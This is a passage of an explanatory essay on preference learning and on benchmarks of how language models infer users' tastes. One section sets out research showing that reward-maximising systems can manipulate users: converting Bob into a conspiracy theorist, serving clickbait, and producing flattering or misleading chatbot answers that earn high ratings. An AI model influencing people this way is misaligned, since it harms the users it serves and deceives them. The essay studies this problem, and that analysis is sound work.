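Slovic concludes that people often construct preferences when asked instead of looking them up. But the same reversals would occur if the students had fixed preferences and misreported them whenever they had to name a price. Slovic also warns against treating choices as the true preference just because prices look distorted next to them. Deciding whether the students constructed their preferences or misreported them requires an assumption about how people turn preferences into answers, and Armstrong and Mindermann argued that behaviour alone can't supply it.

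Some constructed preferences don't last. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision, but had returned to their starting point a week later. In a second experiment, the preferences returned within 15 minutes. This suggests that people have fairly stable preferences to return to, and that a learner should be careful with answers people give while deciding.

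### When recommendations change tastes

Asking a person a question can influence the answer, and a recommender may influence a person's preferences for years. Suppose a customer who cares most about speed sees mostly cheap flights for a year and gets used to them. His assistant eventually infers with certainty that he cares most about price, which is true by then. A claim that the assistant has found his true preference therefore has to specify when he held it.

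Even if the options shown change the customer's later preferences, the learner's rule for choosing options still cancels out of Bayes' rule. But the learner also needs a model of how the options change preferences, or it will infer that the customer always had tastes that the options created.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what a system should aim for in such cases. It extends the usual model of sequential decisions by letting a system's actions also change the person's cognitive state θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, so the same person may judge the same events differently before and after a change. The paper calls a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach.

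In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob starts out hating the idea and rates the first exposure −100, but that exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates every later exposure +100. The original Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while the converted Bob would want it to show them always. A system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them converts him, because the total over three steps is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100.

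Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two cognitive states and a one-way change between them. If the system can earn a higher long-run average reward after the change than it ever could without the change, then a system that maximises ratings as they come in will find it optimal to cause the change, provided it plans far enough ahead.

They compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them:

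| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | It pays to make people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It can lock in old preferences and leave the person unhappy later |
| Natural shifts | That of the person as they would have become without the system | It gives up on helping people improve on that path, and can still cause harmful influence |
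| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, provided the system leaves their natural development unchanged | Often only inaction is allowed |
| Myopic reward | The person's about the next step only | Some bad influence, such as clickbait, pays off in one step |
| Privileged reward | That of one cognitive state chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous improvement | Every cognitive state must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often only inaction qualifies |

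Carroll and colleagues argue that current systems already resemble some of these. Recommenders that learn from clicks come close to optimizing real-time reward. Standard chatbot training is closer to optimizing final reward, because people judge an answer after reading it, so an answer that flatters or misleads them may be rated highly.

Serving someone's initial preferences can also fail, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. Derek's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preference pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he gets.

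Better inference wouldn't solve these problems, because the analysis already assumes that the system knows every reward function and how each action changes them. These rewards alone may not determine whether the influence is acceptable. Suppose Bob's −100 and +100 were instead a child's rewards for piano practice, which the child hates at first and later loves. Many people would then approve of the influence, although the mathematics is the same.

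One response is to limit how far ahead the system plans, but researchers have disagreed about whether that helps. Carroll and colleagues find merit in both positions. A system with a short horizon can't carry out slow manipulation, and has less time to benefit from manipulation. But it also can't account for delayed harms, such as the trust a site loses by serving clickbait. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

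Another response is to ask people which changes in themselves they would welcome. In one of the paper's examples, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. She later asks it to forget that instruction and order fast food. Her first instruction was a judgment about her future preferences. Carroll and colleagues say that letting reward functions evaluate such changes directly might clarify which kinds of influence are legitimate. However, Alice may also have changed her mind about which changes she would welcome, so the assistant would still need to know whether to follow her earlier or later judgment.

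A fair objection is that these are toy examples, built to make each objective fail. The paper states that they show only that failure is possible, and calls for studies with real human data. It also expresses cautious optimism, because people can, without a theory of how to do so, help friends whose wishes change.

Such studies would need to measure influence. Carroll and colleagues define it as any difference from how the person's reward function would have developed if the system had done nothing, and they admit that "doing nothing" can be hard to define in practice. A film service could estimate the difference by withholding recommendations from a random group of users and comparing how their tastes and other users' tastes develop, although users without recommendations would still hear about popular films from friends.

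## Whether language models narrow in on a user's preferences

Many people now reveal their preferences to a language model, which takes the history of choices as text and calculates a probability for each possible next word. Unlike the Bayesian learner assumed in the earlier sections, it has no explicit prior over a list of candidate preferences, and no step in which it multiplies odds by a likelihood ratio.

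A language model might still behave as if it had done the Bayesian calculation. Xie and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a model would do so if it had learned the distribution of its training documents perfectly, but no real model has. We therefore can't apply theorems about Bayes' rule to a language model without measuring how it behaves with a longer history.

### Five rounds of flights

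Qiu and colleagues gave their flight task to language models as well as to the exact Bayesian Assistant. In each round, a model recommended one of three flights and then saw which one the user had chosen. The researchers then tested the model on 100 new sets of flights without telling it the answers. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, and the Bayesian Assistant, the benchmark for comparison, improved from 58% to 81% over the five rounds.

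Five of the eight language models barely improved, gaining three percentage points of accuracy or less between the first round and the fifth and finishing between 37% and 42%. Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 45% to 51%, Qwen 2.5 32B from 42% to 49%, and Llama 3 70B from 45% to 58%. Llama 3 70B, the best of the eight, was only as accurate after five choices as the Bayesian Assistant was after one. People who took the assistant's place with a sample of 48 of the users improved from 39% to 47%.

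The language models showed no meaningful improvement even with 30 rounds. Asking them to reason step by step didn't help much, nor did giving them the flights as plain numbers. A bad prior might explain a slow start, since the simulated users are as likely to prefer expensive flights as cheap ones, whereas a model trained on text about real travellers is presumably biased towards predicting a preference for cheap ones. It wouldn't explain the lack of later improvement, because these users never make mistakes and a Bayesian learner with the same prior would recover quickly.

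All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, so the figures describe systems several generations older than the best ones of late 2026. The training experiment that followed may stay relevant for longer. Qiu and colleagues trained three of the smaller models on example conversations, ten for each simulated user. In one version, the assistant in the examples always recommended the flight the user went on to choose. In the other, it recommended the Bayesian Assistant's best guess, which was often wrong. The table gives accuracy after one round and after five.

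| Model | Untrained | Trained on correct answers | Trained on Bayesian guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% → 37% | 50% → 61% | 57% → 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% → 38% | 48% → 62% | 57% → 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% → 37% | 43% → 53% | 55% → 68% |

A model learns more from the Bayesian guesses, even though some are wrong, than from the correct answers, because the guesses are less noisy. After one round, even the exact Bayesian calculation picks the wrong flight about 42% of the time, so the history gave no good reason to expect many of the correct answers in round two. A model that trains on those answers has to work out which part of each one it could have predicted. In principle, enough correct answers would still teach it the right probabilities, because those probabilities minimise its average training error.

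The improvement carried over to tasks the models hadn't trained on, including hotel recommendations and a shopping task with real products. Researchers can't easily write down an exact Bayesian learner for the shopping task, so this kind of training may be useful where the exact calculation isn't available. However, five rounds are too few to show where the trained models' accuracy would level off.

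### Beliefs inside the model

Because a good recommendation is weak evidence about the posterior behind it, Tsvilodub and colleagues looked inside the trained models, mainly Gemma 2 9B. The version trained on Bayesian guesses made the same recommendation as the Bayesian Assistant 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on correct answers.

Some of the models' behaviour is consistent with Bayes' rule. The rule multiplies likelihood ratios, so the order of the evidence should not matter, and shuffling the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained model. When the model trained on guesses disagreed with the Bayesian Assistant, it usually favoured the assistant's second choice, with an average probability of 52%, compared with 17% for the assistant's last choice. For the model trained on correct answers, the figures were 48% and 26%.

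The researchers looked for beliefs in the language models using probes, which are simple formulas for predicting the Bayesian Assistant's posterior from a model's internal activity. The probes worked on both trained models, mainly from the middle layers onwards, and better on the one trained on guesses. They barely worked on the untrained model.

A successful probe shows that a model's activity contains information about the user's preferences, but not that the model uses it. To test this, Tsvilodub and colleagues averaged the model's activity across users with a strong preference, such as for short flights, and blended that average into its activity during another conversation. If the model uses the information, its recommendation should change when the injected preference favours a different flight and otherwise stay the same. The model trained on guesses behaved this way 77% of the time,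 with both cases weighted equally. The model trained on correct answers did so 52% of the time, close to chance. Injecting a random pattern of the same strength had almost no effect.

They also calculated the best recommendation from the beliefs the probes had found. For the model trained on guesses, this raised agreement with the Bayesian Assistant only from 84% to 86%, so most of its remaining errors seem to come from imperfect beliefs. For the other model, agreement rose from 69% to 78%, so it had learned more about its user than its recommendations reflected.

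Even the better model probably doesn't keep a running posterior. When the researchers restricted its internal connections so that evidence could only pass from one round to the next, agreement fell from 84% to 56%. When they instead let the model gather evidence from all the rounds at once but not pass it along, agreement fell only to 68%. Since both restrictions lowered agreement, this is only a hint about how the model works. If it is right, the model rereads the whole history each time, and its success depends on how well it can reread a long history.

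### Longer and messier histories

An assistant's history with a real user may include months of conversation, most of it irrelevant to the next question. Irrelevant material doesn't affect a Bayesian learner's conclusions, because the material has a likelihood ratio of 1, but there is no guarantee that a language model will ignore it.

In the broadest recent test, *Benchmarking Personal Intelligence Agents on Long-Horizon Real-User Daily Traces*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people to log daily activities such as meals, work and shopping for four to six weeks, and to answer 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. They gave the logs to 54 language models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and asked the models to predict the answers. Each question had four options, so random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

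Average accuracy rose from 34.8% with no information about the person to 47.2% with the full log, and the best model reached 55.0%. Adding a written profile of the person raised the average by only another 3.5 points. But these figures compare a full log with none, so they don't show whether the last fortnight of records improved accuracy beyond what the first fortnight allowed.

About half of the events in the logs were synthetic. Zhang and colleagues generated them to fill gaps, and included behavioural clues to participants' survey answers. When they removed the synthetic events, the accuracy of four representative models fell by 2 to 11 points, so some of the benefit of the logs came from clues the researchers had added.

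Accuracy depended heavily on whether the records were relevant to the question. In tests with three sizes of GPT-5, removing all leisure events from the log lowered accuracy on questions about leisure by 12.8 points. Giving the models only the leisure events raised it by 20.8 points compared with giving them no history.

In the condition that gave the models the most help, they also received a vague summary of the person's survey answers, and the best model, GPT-6 Astra, got only 73.2% right. Zhang and colleagues treat each participant's answers as 100% correct, but people often answer a close question differently when asked it again, so even a perfect learner might make some of the remaining errors.

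A test with simulated histories separates finding the evidence from using it. Okite, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *LUCid*, wrote questions whose best answer depends on a fact about the user that appears only in a conversation on some other topic. Someone asks for a workout routine, for example, and an old chat about something else reveals their age. The researchers deliberately surrounded the useful conversation with others that looked more relevant to the question. They then checked how often four models' answers suited the user:

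| Model | No history | Full history | Only the useful conversation | The fact itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 46% | 49% | 74% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 49% | 78% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 47% | 51% | 71% | 95% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43% | 57% | 80% | 96% |

For three of the four models, having the full history was hardly better than having none. The full history includes the useful conversation, so a Bayesian learner would have done as well with the full history as with that conversation alone. The models lost 19 to 29 points because of material that contained no evidence about the user. These were small, cheap models and histories of about 50 conversations, so the results may not apply to the largest models.

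Instead of reading the full history, many assistants search it for passages that resemble the question. This worked even worse here. Okite and colleagues found that, on the hardest questions, a standard search put the useful conversation among its top five results less than 1% of the time. This kind of search can miss a chat about childhood television that would help answer a question about a workout, because the two have little text or subject matter in common.

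Irrelevant material isn't always so harmful. *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that six OpenAI models of the GPT-5 period did no better when the researchers cut the history from 128,000 tokens to 32,000 by removing irrelevant conversations. The results probably differ because those conversations were about debugging code and solving mathematics problems, which a model can easily ignore when someone asks for a restaurant, while Okite and colleagues chose distractions that were hard to ignore.

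### Users who don't fit the pattern

Jiang and colleagues simulated users who rarely state what they like. For example, a user might ask for help with an email that mentions where they eat. The models then had to choose which of four reasonable replies to a new request suited that user. They chose correctly 48.9% of the time when the preference fitted a stereotype of the user's background, 41.6% when it was neutral, and 33.0% when it went against the stereotype.

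Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on what is typical of a population instead of what the individual has said. That may be true, but a good Bayesian learner would show a similar gap when it had little evidence. Suppose a travel assistant starts with odds of 9:1 that a student puts price first, because nine in ten students do. A student who puts speed first then takes the faster flight. With the earlier likelihood ratios, that choice lowers the odds to 3:1, which still favors price. It takes three such choices in a row to bring the odds to 3:1 in favor of speed.

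A consistent learner would close the gap in accuracy between typical and unusual users as evidence built up. This benchmark can't show whether language models do that, because it presents each preference in a single short conversation. A better test would reveal the same unusual preference once, five times and twenty times, and plot the accuracy for typical and unusual users. If the two curves stayed apart, the models would be relying on the stereotype despite the added evidence.

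Some other errors are harder to justify. When a history mentioned somebody else's preferences, such as those in a message the user wanted to translate, the models distinguished them from the user's own only 17.5% of the time. For a Bayesian learner, this would be an error in the choice model, and more history would make it worse if the user often translated messages for the same friend.

As with the flights, training helped. Jiang and colleagues trained a model with only 4 billion parameters on 18,000 similar questions about other simulated users. It scored 53.8%, against 45.6% for GPT-5-Chat. Another version, which kept a short written summary of the user and updated it as it read, scored 55.2%. The training and test questions came from the same generator, so part of the gain may come from learning patterns specific to that generator.

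Training can also produce a learner that ignores the individual. Variational preference learning trains two neural networks together. An encoder turns a user's past comparisons into an approximate posterior over a hidden description of that user, and a predictor uses the description to guess the user's next choice. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-Guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that this method can lead to posterior collapse, in which the encoder returns the same posterior whatever the user chose. When they reversed every choice a user had made, a collapsed encoder's output didn't change.

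The collapse happens because the training objective penalises the encoder for moving the posterior away from the prior. If the predictor does fairly well without information about the user, the loss is lowest when the posterior equals the prior, and a longer history then has no effect on the inferred preferences.

With four constructed types of user, the method collapsed in every setting Kim and Kim tried. It predicted about 57% of choices correctly, the same as a model that treats everyone alike. They prevented the collapse by training the encoder to give mirrored posteriors for a user and an imaginary user with the opposite choices, which raised accuracy to about 62%. The experiments used small Llama models, but someone who saw only the 57% average accuracy could mistake a collapsed learner for a personalised one with modest performance.

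### Preferences that have changed

Preferences may also drift over a long history. In *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) first measured how often this happens. They asked 160 people to name an experience they had planned, such as a trip, and to rate six preferences that it might affect. Two weeks later, they rated the preferences again. For 17.5% of the experiences that had taken place or were under way, two to five of the six ratings had moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this may be noise, since people's ratings also move when nothing has happened.

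They then generated six months of conversation, about 163,000 tokens, for each of 360 simulated users. In one case, a woman who enjoys Socratic discussion becomes a chief executive and from then on prefers direct advice. She mentions the new job without saying that her taste in conversation has changed. Later, a model has to pick the reply she would like best from five options, one of which suits her old preference.

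Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate of 25 models, at 52.8%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing. Scores could fall below chance because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models, some of them among the 25, had all answered wrongly without the history. The absolute scores are therefore less informative than the comparisons between conditions.

All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but only by 2.7 points on average. When they were wrong about a changed preference, they picked the outdated option 29.2% of the time, compared with 25% if they had spread their errors evenly. Li and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models remember the old preference but fail to update it. The effect is real but small. A model that remembered perfectly but couldn't update would pick the outdated option every time, whereas about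 70% of these errors matched neither the old preference nor the new one. Models seem to struggle mostly with connecting any preference, changed or not, to a suitable reply.

More evidence for the new preference didn't reliably improve accuracy either. In the conversations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated, average accuracy was 21.5% when the new preference came up more often than the old one, and 29.2% when it came up less often. The pattern was similar in the conversations that OpenAI's o3 generated, and slightly reversed in those from Gemini 3 Flash. A Bayesian learner with a correct model should get better at recognising the new preference as the user expresses it more often.

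Li and colleagues tested two newer models on 200 of the questions. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra was right 28.5% of the time and Gemini 4 Argon 63.5%. Accuracy fell to 27.0% and 58.0% when the models saw only the relevant conversations, a few thousand tokens, so the length of the history was not the problem. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, accuracy rose by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon.

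A promotion doesn't prove that a person's tastes have changed, so Li and colleagues checked whether people could infer the intended preference. Three human annotators saw the old preference, the conversation about the life event and the five possible values. A majority picked the intended value in 87% of the 60 cases. The clues are therefore usually strong enough for people, although the annotators had an easier task than the models because they chose between named preferences rather than finished replies.

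Summarizing the history lowered accuracy in this test. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon fell to 21.5% and 42.0% when they answered only from their own notes on the relevant conversations, even though they were instructed to record any changed preferences. Taking notes had helped the model that Jiang and colleagues trained for the task, so models may need training to select what to record.

### Giving the inference to an explicit learner

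Several of these tests suggest that language models are better at acting on a preference than at inferring it. The four models in the workout test used the crucial fact about 95% of the time once they were told it, and one plain sentence was enough to help GPT-6 Astra. A company could therefore use an ordinary Bayesian learner to infer preferences and pass the result to the language model, much as CAPE used a small model of users to choose the questions and GPT-4.1 to write the answers.

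*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimates how quickly such a learner could infer a user's preferences. It uses about 115,000 votes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models, to estimate how much tastes vary across people for 17 characteristics of an answer or the model behind it, such as accuracy, length, tables and emoji. For instance, people on average slightly prefer an answer with a table, but the estimates imply that 42% prefer an answer without one.

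They then simulated users with tastes drawn from these estimates. In each round, a user saw two answers to a new question and picked one or rejected both. One answer came from the model that currently looked best for that user, and the other from a model chosen at random to keep the comparisons varied. After each choice, the learner updated an approximate posterior over the user's tastes and used it to select the best of ten models' answers to other questions.

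Ten comparisons closed 29% of the gap between knowing only the average person's tastes and knowing the user's own. Forty closed 58%, so the last 30 added only as much as the first ten. Users would prefer the selected answer to the best single model's answer 53% of the time before any feedback, 60% after 40 comparisons, and 65% if the learner knew their tastes exactly.

These figures come from close to ideal conditions. The simulated users follow the same logit model the learner assumes, the learner's prior closely matches the distribution the users were drawn from, and the users' tastes never change. Real users who always preferred the answer on the left, or who had tastes that the 17 characteristics don't cover, would be harder to learn about.

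Fradkin and colleagues also turned each simulated user's strongest preferences into at most four instructions, such as a request for concise answers, and gave them to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The estimated utilities predict that users would prefer the resulting answer to the model's usual one 68% of the time. When the preferences were inferred from 40 choices, the method kept 63% of the improvement in utility. However, the researchers scored the answers with the estimated utilities rather than human judges, and 42% of the improvement came from adding links, which raise an answer's score for users who like links, whether or not the links work.

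A more basic uncertainty is whether users had lasting preferences to learn. Arena links only some votes to the same person, mostly within a single sitting, and Fradkin and colleagues didn't use those links. Their data therefore can't separate lasting differences between people from passing differences between requests, just as anonymous bookings can't distinguish two travellers from one who wavers. The votes would look the same whether 42% of people always disliked tables or everybody disliked them 42% of the time. In the second case, neither 40 comparisons nor 40,000 would help the learner decide whether to put a table in the next answer.
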